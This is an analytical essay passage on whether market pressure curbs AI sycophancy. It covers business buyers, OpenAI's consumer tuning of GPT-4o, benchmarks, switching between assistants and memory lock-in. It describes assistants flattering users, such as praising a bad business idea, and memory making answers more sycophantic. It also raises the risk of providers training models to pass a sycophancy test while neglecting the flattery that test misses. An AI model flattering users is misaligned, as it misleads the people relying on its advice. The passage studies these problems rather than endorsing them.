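Business customers are probably the strongest check on sycophancy. A firm that uses AI to write software can see whether the program runs, and one that uses it to answer customers can count the complaints. These firms have reason to compare several models on their own work before signing a contract, which is close to what Collina and colleagues assume. A manager who wants praise for a weak strategy may still choose a flattering assistant, but the firm loses money if it relies on bad answers.

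This protects ordinary users only if they get the same model. Providers can tune the consumer version separately, as OpenAI did when it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to software developers when it retired the model from ChatGPT.

Public benchmarks give companies a reason to compete on accuracy, but mostly on questions with a known answer. A model can score well in mathematics and still praise a user's bad business idea. Before April 2025, OpenAI's tests didn't measure this kind of sycophancy either. A published sycophancy test could help, particularly if business buyers paid attention to it. However, companies might then train for the test and neglect the kinds of flattery it misses.

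Individual users can switch assistants more easily than they can switch banks, since they can paste the same question into a rival's app and compare the answers within a minute. This helps people who want frank advice find it, but it equally helps people who want more warmth, and some of the #Keep4o protesters talked of moving to Google's Gemini. Easy switching makes providers respond to what users notice and care about, so it protects users only weakly against errors they enjoy.

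Memory makes switching assistants harder. An assistant that knows a user's job, family and past projects gives better answers than a new one, even if the new one is franker, so the provider can let quality slip a little before the user leaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that memory can also make answers more sycophantic. OpenAI saw this in some cases too, though it had no evidence of a general effect. On the other hand, a provider that expects to keep a customer for years has more to lose if the customer discovers that its advice was bad. Letting users take their stored memories to a rival would restore some of the pressure to serve them well, but only from users who had noticed a reason to leave.
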